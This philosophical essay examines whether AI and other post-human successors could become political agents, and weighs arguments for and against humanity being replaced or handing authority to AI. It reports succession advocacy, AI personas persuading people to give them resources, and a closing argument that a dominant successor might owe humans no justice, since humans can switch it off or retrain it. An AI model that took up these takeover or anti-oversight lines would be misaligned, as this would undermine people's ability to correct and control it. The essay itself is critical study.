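# Post-human successors as political agents: constraints, rights, lock-in and the transfer of authority

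## What a successor species is, and when it counts as a political agent

In writing about the long-run future, a successor is a kind of being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and that takes over from them as the main agent of civilisation. The usual candidates are technologically altered humans, computer copies of human minds, and artificial intelligence. Much of the literature is about whether such beings could exist and whether their lives would be good. There are also political questions about who would make the rules, who could enforce them, and what the remaining humans could demand. Answering these questions requires careful definitions, because writers use "posthuman", "agent" and "person" in different senses.

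A successor is defined by descent and function: it comes from humanity, and it runs the farms, courts, armies and laboratories that humans used to run. A small community of genetically altered people living quietly under an ordinary government would not qualify, because it has not taken over these roles. Invaders from another planet who conquered the Earth would have taken them over, but they would not be successors because they did not come from humanity. Successors could be billions of rival individuals or a single agency with no rivals, which theorists call a singleton.

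### Origins of the idea

The idea of a successor species is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler asked what creature would follow humanity "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. He expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, since machines could not reproduce without human help. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined a split within the human species instead. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would mechanise their bodies and settle space until a barrier separated them from unaltered humans. Unaltered humans would keep the Earth, possibly as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they lived in one. Bernal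 gave this, or something like it, about an even chance. He also noted that the split was held back because science had to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists still felt part of it.

Olaf Stapledon, a British novelist and philosopher, added a war between a species and the successor it designed. In *Last and First Men* (1930), his fictional history of the far future, a species of giant artificial brains designs its own replacements because it has reached the limit of what it can know. The brains give the new species a lifespan of about three thousand years instead of immortality, so that it will not take itself for life's final form. The new species asserts its independence anyway, the brains try to tyrannise it, and the war wipes out the brains and much of the new species. Stapledon called the book an essay in myth, and it is not evidence, but it presented succession as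 a conflict over authority. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He expected the takeover to be complete once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, which Butler's machines could not do.

### Three routes and three outcomes

The least exotic route to a successor species is to modify human descendants. Parents, doctors or governments alter genes, brains or bodies over one or more generations, and each generation is still born to the one before. The other routes lead to digital minds, which run on computers. Engineers may build or train such a mind as AI, or copy the working structure of a particular human brain to make an emulation.

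*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes how a human mind might be copied into a computer. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models them. By pressing and releasing a button, the patient switches between the program and the tissue, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and repeats the procedure on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. There it can think a thousand times faster, copy itself, and merge its memories with those of others. This is a thought experiment, but if the procedure worked, an emulation would begin life with a human's memories, loyalties and grudges, and with abilities that no human has. Moravec thought a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second.

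Whatever the route, succession could leave humans in one of three conditions. They might die out. Bernal allowed for this, writing that if humans and their successors could not share a world, the better organised group would reduce the other's numbers in self-defence. Humans might instead survive without influence, as in Butler's letter, either because economies, states and cultures slowly stop needing them (gradual disempowerment) or because they deliberately transfer governing authority to AI (a handover). Or they might gradually change into something else, leaving no displaced group to object.

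Gradual change would be the hardest to notice while it was happening. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes such a change from the perspective of the person undergoing it. It begins with a cured knee, a sharper memory and better conversation, all within the ordinary human range. By their 170th birthday, the same person speaks a language that grew out of English and uses it to share thoughts that no unaltered human could have. At no single step in the story does a successor replace a human. The astronomer Martin Rees, writing for the website Edge, thought the post-human era might be only centuries away, but noted that experts dispute the pace.

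### What makes a being posthuman

A posthuman is, loosely, a being with human origins whose capacities or way of life lie well outside the present human range. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, settles for possible descendants who are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". (Critical posthumanism in the humanities, which Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, describes as an attack on humanism for its human-centredness, is a different subject that shares the name.)

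Bostrom defines a posthuman more exactly, as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for five centuries would therefore qualify.

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, thinks a successor species should not be defined by enhancement. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he points out that a technical change might take away as much as it adds. Descendants who shared thoughts directly between brains might lose language, and with it the capacity to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. They would be very unlike us, but hardly enhanced in the usual sense. Roden also wants to avoid having to say what the essence of humanity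 is, so he starts from the "Wide Human", the network of people, domestic animals, languages, cities and machines that keep one another going. A thing, such as a toothbrush or a pet pig, belongs as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it.

Roden defines descent just as broadly. A being is a wide human descendant if it was produced by a technically mediated process that was caused by any part of the Wide Human, biological or technological, or by an earlier wide descendant. The disconnection thesis is that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of a being that did. A being ceases to belong when it gains the ability to function and replicate outside the human network. In a later paper, *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), Roden stresses that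 whatever leaves must be an agent and able to acquire purposes that humans did not set, since otherwise every ruin and discarded phone would be posthuman.

He prefers this to the philosopher Nicholas Agar's earlier biological test, under which posthumans appear when enhanced people can no longer interbreed with unenhanced people. Engineers could move genes across that barrier, and AIs and emulations do not breed.

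Roden was doing metaphysics, but his test of independence is more relevant to politics than Bostrom's test of capacities. A three-hundred-year-old dentist with a perfect memory is posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but she may still pay her taxes, obey the courts and need other people's services. Her capacities alone don't determine whether anyone can restrain her. Independence is a much better guide, because governments restrain people partly through things that others can withhold, such as food, wages, protection and company. A population that can feed, power and reproduce itself without humans has lost one large reason to bargain with them, whatever its intelligence. Bostrom was asking whether a posthuman life could be good for the one who lives it, and he expressly set social consequences aside.

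However, a successor can have either independence or power without the other. A few self-sufficient machines on an asteroid would pass Roden's test but govern nobody. Butler's machines ruled while humans still fed, repaired and bred them, so they would be successors that never disconnect. AI systems could also depend on humans for a long time, running ministries and markets on electricity supplied by human crews.

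Roden's notion of agency is also thin. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive. The reviewer of his book *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that such a being might be an agent without being a moral agent, and wanted more on the difference. Roden deliberately allows for this. His extreme case is the "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any part of itself. It could never work out which of its beliefs the next alteration would delete, so it would have no use for concepts such as belief or intention, and nobody could make a treaty with it.

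Roden concedes that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, and it might be slow or partial. A treaty or law meant to take effect "on disconnection" would therefore have no clear start date. He also argues that a "state politics" of disconnection is impossible, because a collective decision about becoming posthuman presupposes an answer to who has a voice in it, which the change itself puts in dispute. This seems too strong, since people have founded states even though no electorate had voted on who would vote in the first election.

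### What makes a being a political agent

A political agent is a being or group that can make claims, hold power, enter agreements, and obey, break or change shared rules. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines a simpler kind of agent, the intentional agent, as one that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List argues that firms and states do too, because social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without ascribing goals to them. AI systems can also meet the conditions, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not meet them as a group. Political agency also requires dealing with others under rules, so a wolf is not a political agent, because it cannot agree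 to a border even though it has beliefs and desires in List's sense.

Three other statuses are easy to confuse with political agency. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for their own sake, whether or not it can act politically. Most writers on AI ground moral status in sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Moral status doesn't bring power with it. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) notes that no one really disputes that pigs are sentient, yet their sentience does little to improve their situation. A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, such as a corporation. Animals mostly lack this status, on the ground that they cannot bear duties, although *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) records that some jurisdictions grant them a qualified standing. A tool may have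 enormous effects, but someone else's purposes explain what it does. List suggests that some limited systems, such as robotic floor cleaners, are best seen as advanced tools.

In political philosophy, personhood is more demanding than political agency. John Rawls held that a person, for purposes of justice, has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to form and pursue an idea of what makes life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with no experiences could in principle be a person, able to make valid claims in its own right. They do not think current systems have these powers, and expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. The powers must also persist over a life, so a program that runs for several minutes is a poor candidate even if it is sentient. *How Should the Law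 Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports near consensus that a being with both sentience and moral agency is a person, but controversy over whether either is enough alone.

The weaker notion is more useful for questions of rule, because a tyrant with no sense of justice is still a political agent, and often a formidable one. An argument about whether successors would deserve a voice does not settle whether they would have power, or vice versa.

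### Five test cases

| Case | Successor? | Posthuman for Bostrom? | Posthuman for Roden? | Political agent? | Moral patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary children | No | No | No | As they grow up | Yes |
| A corporation | Not while people run it | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A colony apart for 10,000 years | Only if it has changed in kind and become dominant | Only if its members' capacities have grown greatly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
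| A society of emulations | Once it runs civilisation | Yes, if it runs faster than brains do | Once it can do without people | Yes | Disputed |
| An AI that advises every minister | Possibly | By the letter, if its general cognition far exceeds ours | Not while it depends on people | Depends on whose goals it serves | Unknown |

Children descend from their parents and take over their roles, replacing them completely about once a century. They are not successors only because they are the same kind of being as their parents. The definition therefore depends on the word "kind", whose boundaries are blurred, as gradual succession shows. A newborn is also a moral patient years before it becomes a political agent, so the two statuses can arrive at different times.

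A corporation is a human-made agent that can sign contracts, sue, lobby and break the law. It may outlive its founders, and in some industries it has more influence than any individual. *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?* (List, 2016) tentatively argues, from a theory that ties consciousness to the integration of information, that such bodies have no experiences. If so, they have power and legal rights but no interests that matter for their own sake. Corporations don't count as successors while humans staff them, but if AI systems replaced every employee and director, the same legal person would continue with no humans in it.

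It is hard to say whether the colonists have left what Roden calls the Wide Human or taken part of it with them, because they live outside the Earth's network but brought crops, languages and machines from it. Distance alone does not satisfy his definition, which requires technical alteration to cause the break. Ten thousand years of ordinary evolution would not change the colonists much either. Roden's own example of change on roughly that scale is the spread of adult lactose tolerance after the invention of dairy farming. Colonists who edited their genes could change much more in the same time. In either case, they would be political agents from the day they landed, able to make claims and to keep or break rules, even if no one on Earth was near enough to hear them.

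Emulations would count as posthuman for Bostrom almost at once because of their speed, but for Roden only once they ran their own power stations and chip factories. Their political agency is least in doubt, since a faithful copy of a person who could keep a promise can presumably keep one too. Their moral status is less certain because it depends on whether a computer can have experiences, unless Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that the moral powers are enough for it.

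The ministerial adviser is the hardest of the five cases to classify. It holds no office, has no vote and signs nothing, so formally it is a tool. Bernal predicted in 1929 that bodies of scientific experts would probably never become more than advisory, but that real sovereignty would drift to them anyway. Under List's criterion, the system is a tool of government if the ministers' goals explain the pattern of its advice. If the goals of the company that trained it explain the pattern better, the company holds the power. The system is a candidate for political agency only if neither explanation works and observers have to ascribe goals to the system itself. Function is a separate and more practical test. Ministers could occasionally overrule the system, on matters large and small, to find out whether their departments can still carry out a decision it advised against.

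## Arguments for and against letting successors replace humanity

People who favour succession often conflate three independent claims: that it will happen, that it would be good, and that nobody may resist it. Someone could think succession certain but terrible and try to delay it, or look forward to it and still think that anyone is entitled to stay out. Some advocates go well beyond the handover of governing authority that people disputed in 2026, and would let the human species end.

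### Whether succession is inevitable

The best-known argument that succession will happen comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by reward. He set it out in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
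2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

The first step describes the world accurately, but countries can hold back a particular technology without agreeing on how to run the world. The economist Robin Hanson, who himself defends artificial successors, complains about such restraint in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023). He writes that the public "basically voted no" on nuclear energy fifty years ago, and that something similar has happened more recently with the genetic engineering of humans. No world government organised either refusal. Both were incomplete, which might not be enough with AI, since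 one country that went ahead could produce the successor. But this shows only that restraint would be difficult, and Sutton's argument requires it to fail eventually.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A group that cannot choose goals together lacks control in this sense, and Sutton describes humanity as such a group. But they add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at one level need not mean losing it at another. Even if humanity as a whole has never had much control over its future, particular states have a good deal of control over who may build a large data centre.

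The second step is probably unnecessary. Sutton observes that parents make intelligent beings without understanding intelligence, and engineers might do the same with machines. Succession would then be easier to achieve, but it would also be harder to trust, because Sutton's enthusiasm rests partly on people understanding the new minds and being able to design them deliberately.

The third step is hard to dispute if development continues. Chess programs kept improving after they overtook the world champion, and there is no obvious reason why other abilities should be limited to the human range. Only a decision to stop development would prevent AI from exceeding that range, so this step depends heavily on the first.

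The fourth step, from intelligence to power, is the least secure. Intelligence turns into power only when whatever has it also has goals, some way to act on them, and the ability to keep what it gains. A chess program can beat every human alive and still own nothing. Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. A reader commenting on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* points out that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but don't, because they have diverse interests and don't see themselves as a group. The link looks much tighter between species, as human power over gorillas shows. Sutton's claim is also about the long run, in which even a modest advantage may be enough.

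If someone gave each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is well short of certainty, although it isn't exactly the probability of succession, which could also happen in some other way.

Succession might be a disaster even if it is inevitable, and Sutton agrees. He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, although he encourages people to feel proud of their artificial "offspring" and thinks the world is already in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Even if succession is inevitable, there would also be a lot left to decide, including when it happens, on what terms, and who the successors are.

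### Better lives for later generations

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that replacing humanity would be good. Shiller starts by assuming that engineers will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the things that make human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.

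Shiller's moral premise is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. The premise allows for such changes because almost any large policy affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Most people already accept that it is wrong to enrich ourselves through global warming when this harms later generations far more than it benefits us, even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision. Shiller argues that in such cases we can only choose between a better-off population and a different, worse-off one, because we can't raise or lower the well-being of particular future people. If we must avoid choosing the worse-off population, it's hard to see why we would have no reason to choose the better-off one.

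The last premise is that humans need a lot of food, land and energy, which could instead support artificial lives that are better and need fewer resources. Shiller concludes that once such lives are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them. He does not call for killing or coercion. Each generation would have fewer human children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also does not claim that people who kept having children would be doing wrong. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that the same reasoning requires replacing all animal life on Earth.

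The argument for replacement is strong if one adds up well-being, though Shiller does not insist on doing so. Suppose an artificial life contained twice the well-being of a human life and used a tenth of the resources. The same planet would then support twenty times as much well-being, or none if the successors had no experiences. Someone who sought only to maximise expected well-being would replace humanity if the successors had more than a one in twenty chance of being conscious.

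Few people would risk replacing humanity with machines that might feel nothing, and they wouldn't have to, because they could wait until they knew more. Even a century's delay would be a very small loss compared with a world permanently empty of experience. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that this doubt does not answer the moral question, so anyone who relies on it may have to give way when the science of mind improves. Some philosophers would attribute personhood to AI systems without experiences, but that does not help Shiller, because his argument is about how well lives go for those who live them.

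The phrase "comparatively low cost" is also open to challenge, because many people would regard the end of their families, languages and traditions as an enormous loss even if it hurt nobody. Artificial offspring might reduce that loss. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making them could add meaning to human lives, partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die. But this is a reason to create artificial beings, not to let them replace us, since they could carry on our projects just as well alongside human children.

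Shiller would let a "token number" of humans remain for the sake of diversity, so the dispute seems to be more about how much of the Earth humanity should keep than about whether it should exist. He also accepts that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises, and the cost premise seems to be the one to reject.

### Descendants who would be strangers anyway

Hanson begins his defence of succession by arguing that anyone who fears AI because it won't share our values should fear our human descendants too. Human cultures change easily. They have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly track technical and economic change, and he expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, then even without AI, descendants with ordinary human bodies will soon have values that people today would find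 alien, perhaps soon enough for the generations to overlap and fight.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson uses this point to criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book, argues that an AI's makers can learn little from training it about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson replies that natural selection and culture shape people in a similar way, so anyone who accepts this reasoning would also have to condemn any descendants who had changed.

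Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed something important and uncomfortable, but disagrees with him about what follows. He argues that AIs that fit into the human economy might not have anything like human values, and that laws that now deter murder might not restrain AIs that held most of the hard power. More fundamentally, if ordinary drift in values would lead to a worthless future, people who care about the future have reason to take more care over their human descendants, and this doesn't justify relaxing about artificial ones.

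Hanson's supporters can point out that the ancient Greeks would have been appalled by us, and that we are glad they didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even creatures devoted to maximising suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved of us after hearing our reasons. Perhaps someone could have talked Aristotle out of defending slavery, in which case our rejection of it was an improvement by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes, so he has little to say to an ancestor who asks why the change would be good.

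He also argues from kinship, maintaining in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He counts anything that codes for behaviour as genes, and thinks most of that code has been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, music and democracy, which AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He thinks fighting these descendants would be an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts that favour descendants.

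Calling successors our descendants because they inherit our culture stretches the word too far. By that definition, a neighbour's child who picked up your songs and politics would be your descendant. Natural selection is also a poor guide to conduct, since it has favoured infanticide in lions.

Hanson compares restricting AI to forbidding anyone to leave the Earth because the descendants of those who left might one day outnumber those who stayed. He argues that no space people exist yet, so it makes no sense to take sides against them. But if they don't exist, a choice that leads to different people instead doesn't wrong them. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

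Part of the disagreement is about which values matter. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz describes an exchange in which Hanson asks a critic named Katja what specific change would worry her. She suggests AIs that just want to make profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit. Katja answers that people want it more as a means, and that they really want other humans to like them. Her distinction is a serious problem for Hanson's list of inherited traits, because successors could keep banks, markets and even music going long after no one was left to enjoy them.

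### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value.

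Faggella promotes the idea through interviews and invitation-only meetings. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* describes one he held in 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. By his account, the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion. He told Wired that the big laboratories know AI is likely to end humanity, but that their incentives keep them from discussing it. He held another meeting that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

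The argument for letting successors replace humanity starts from the premise that humans are not the only possible source of value, and that minds far beyond ours could contain or create much more of it. Many opponents of succession would grant this. But the argument also requires that people could recognise such a mind and that, if they did, they should put it in charge.

There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines, so a conscious successor would be hard to recognize. What people would "gladly prefer" is also a weak guide, because a capable system could influence their preferences. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), notes that some personas of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he doubts that this reflects much progress in moral philosophy. More capable systems will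 presumably be more persuasive. A mind could also have immense moral value without having any claim to govern others.

Faggella's criteria would rule out many successors. An unconscious system that won an economic race would fail them, however intelligent it was. Hanson's standard is adaptiveness. In an interview with Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order. Competition among successors might favour the adaptive ones whether or not they were conscious, so a successor could easily meet Hanson's standard but fail Faggella's.

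### Loyalty to humanity

Sutton also asked his audience to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is a great transition, like the formation of stars or the beginning of life. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought there was no such point of view. In his lecture "The Human Prejudice", he defended the ordinary belief that it matters morally whether a creature is human. The University of Oregon's notice of the lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, quotes him as saying that those who call this belief a prejudice are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

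*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs and defends the argument that we can favor humans because they matter more to us, even though they have no greater importance independent of our point of view. Human ethics comes from humans, so it is no surprise that much of it is about them. Philosophers who want to replace this attachment with concern for some property, such as rationality or sentience, have to explain why that property counts. If it counts because it matters to us, then being human counts for the same reason. If they answer that a world containing rationality is simply better, they are again assuming that things can be important independent of our point of view.

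Williams then imagined benevolent aliens, smarter and better than us, who conclude that the world would go better if they painlessly removed our prejudices or removed us. He suspected that philosophers who rejected the human prejudice would have to collaborate with the aliens. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group resists another that wants to absorb it. He knew that such loyalties often come with lies and violence.

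Peter Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery, but he said that if one did, we should do what is right and not side with our tribe. Julian Savulescu argued that species is as arbitrary a basis for loyalty as race. He allowed that people could fight back out of self-interest, but Grau points out that this does not answer Williams's question about whether they could do so on moral grounds.

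Williams answers well the charge that wanting humanity to continue is mere bigotry, but his argument is weaker as a reason to oppose every form of succession. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and declines to say when or how much. Successors could also be loyal to their own kind, and Williams could not object to them from any neutral standpoint.

It is also unclear who counts as human for this purpose. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. Grau agrees that this probably wouldn't bother us much, and explains that the relevant concept is the everyday idea of a kind we belong to, not the biologist's idea of a species. If so, an emulation of somebody's sister might well count as human, and an AI that had lived among people for long enough might too. Sutton thinks it is up to us whether to see such beings as part of humanity.

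### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why people find it attractive. He argues that a story in which replacement is noble or destined relieves several tensions. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic and build it anyway, but they want to think of themselves as good people. Extinction is dreadful to think about, and obsolescence is sad. People also don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and a few centuries of experience suggest that technology generally makes life better.

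The story draws on existing attitudes and ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and the image of AIs as our children. People combine these in new ways, and the versions that relieve the most tension spread. One of Kulveit's examples is an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Their argument treats the prediction that the revolution will happen as a reason to help bring it about.

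An explanation of this kind can show that a belief's popularity is poor evidence for it, but not that the belief is false. Homeowners have a motive to believe that house prices will rise, and prices may still rise. If AI researchers would be drawn to succession whether or not it was good, the fact that many of them are drawn to it should carry little weight with anyone else. This doesn't weaken their arguments, because the strength of Shiller's premises doesn't depend on whether people like the conclusion.

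The method can also be used against opponents of succession. A commenter on the essay objected that one could write a very similar piece about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. People who reject succession also have strong motives, such as the fear of death and love for their children. Shiller warns his readers about bias in favour of their own species.

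### Consent and the right to decide

Hardly anyone openly defends the claim that nobody may resist succession. Shiller rules out force, Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Singer was discussing a case he considered fanciful. Writers mostly imply the claim through loaded words. Hanson describes fully aligned AIs as "enslaved", and Sutton warns against "entitlement" among those who were here first.

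Kulveit's main objection is about legitimacy. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways of bringing about succession are force and trickery. He adds that the living have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential future humans, or against the wishes of their ancestors. This is less convincing, because our ancestors wanted many things that we were right to abandon, and people who never exist cannot complain. But the objection about force and trickery is strong, and the first step of Sutton's argument makes it stronger, because if no institution speaks for humanity, none can consent to succession on its behalf.

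Suppose every living person is old enough to decide about succession and accepts it. They have had years to think about it, nobody has manipulated them, and they will live out their lives in comfort and have no human children. It is hard to see how anyone alive has been wronged. Williams's appeal to loyalty also loses most of its force. He held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about, and these people have deliberated and accepted succession.

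Even if every human consented to being replaced, they could be mistaken about whether the successors feel anything. If the successors felt nothing, unanimous consent would not improve a world in which nobody felt anything, and nobody would be left to regret the decision. It would therefore be wise to keep a human community large enough to start again for as long as the doubt lasted.

Suppose that one person in ten refuses, which at today's population is more than 800 million people. They might want only to raise children and govern themselves on their share of the Earth while everyone else makes way for successors. The majority should agree to this, because they are entitled to give up only their own future. Shiller would have to agree as well, since he rules out force, although he had a much smaller remnant in mind. The loss would also be small by his standards. In the example above, if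 the refusers kept a tenth of the resources, the planet would support about eighteen times as much well-being as it does now, instead of twenty times.

The refusers might instead want to stop succession. A veto would let a tenth of humanity decide for the rest, much as opponents of succession accuse its advocates of doing. But majority rule usually applies to decisions that a later majority can reverse, and this one might be irreversible. The refusers could also lose a great deal even if nobody interfered with them, because they would become a weak minority among far more capable beings they had never agreed to live with.

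The majority's right to step aside therefore doesn't include a right to install someone more powerful in its place, unless those who refuse have good reason to expect that they will keep what is theirs. The majority could promise them this, but the people who made the promise would eventually die, and the successors would have to decide whether to keep it.

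## Rough equality of power as a condition of justice

An old argument in political philosophy implies that successors strong enough to break such a promise would commit no injustice by breaking it. On this view, people accept rules of justice because no one is strong enough to do without the rules, and anyone who was that strong would not be bound by them. The Greek historian Thucydides has Athenian envoys make a version of this argument in 416 BC, when they demand the submission of the small island of Melos. In the translation that Fordham University publishes, they tell the Melians that questions of right arise only among parties of similar strength. Otherwise, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

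The argument confuses whether successors would have duties of justice towards humans with whether anything would motivate them to comply. A debtor can owe money that he has no intention of repaying. A conqueror can spare a city for its taxes without thinking that he owes it anything.

### Hobbes, Hume and Rawls

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based his politics on the claim that people are roughly equal in body and mind. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal, because practical wisdom comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. Since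 nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to strike first. The result is a war of all against all, which people can end only by setting up a common power over themselves. Hobbes held that nothing is unjust until that power exists.

Hobbes also considered what would follow if someone were too strong to kill. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. On his account, ordinary people gave up their natural right to rule one another only because they could not enforce it. Hobbes was explaining why God may afflict people who have not sinned, and he derived this right from God's omnipotence, not from God's goodness or from the fact that God made them. By the same reasoning, any being that nobody could resist would escape the rules of justice and would also have a right to rule,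 based on its power.

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), reached a milder conclusion by asking when rules of justice are useful. Dividing goods into mine and yours would be pointless if nature supplied everything anyone could want, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. But in a shipwreck or a famine, people may take what they need to survive. Justice applies in the ordinary condition between these extremes, where goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish.

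Hume then imagines a species of creatures living among us who are rational, but so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and they could have no property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies rough equality of power as the condition of justice here, and calls the passage controversial.

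In the twentieth century, John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them "the circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which human cooperation is possible and necessary. In the passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, these include moderate scarcity, many people living in one territory at the same time, and powers similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest". Under these conditions, everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by uniting against them.

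### The argument applied to successors

Applied to successors, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Justice binds a party towards others only where no party can dominate the rest.
2. Successors could dominate humans.
3. So justice would not bind successors towards humans.

Hume wrote about his weak creatures from the point of view of the strong. If we are the creatures, we would keep our houses and farms only as long as our successors allowed it, and would have no right to assert against a successor who wanted them. We could still hope for gentle treatment, but we would be like guests rather than tenants with a lease. A guest may live more comfortably than a tenant, but has no grounds for complaint when the host wants the room back.

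Gentle treatment is also less secure if the case is reversed and humans are the weaker party. Such treatment depends on what Hume called humanity, a fellow feeling he could take for granted because the strong party in his example was human. An emulation would probably start with this feeling, but an AI might never have it. Under Hume's theory, humans could then expect neither justice nor gentle treatment from that AI.

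The first premise also frees the weaker party from duties of justice. If successors owed humans no justice, humans would owe them none, and people could rob them or sabotage their power stations without acting unjustly. By the same reasoning, humans owe the first successors no justice as long as engineers can switch them off or retrain them, because humans then dominate them. A successor that later became dominant and denied humans justice would be following the same principle as its makers.

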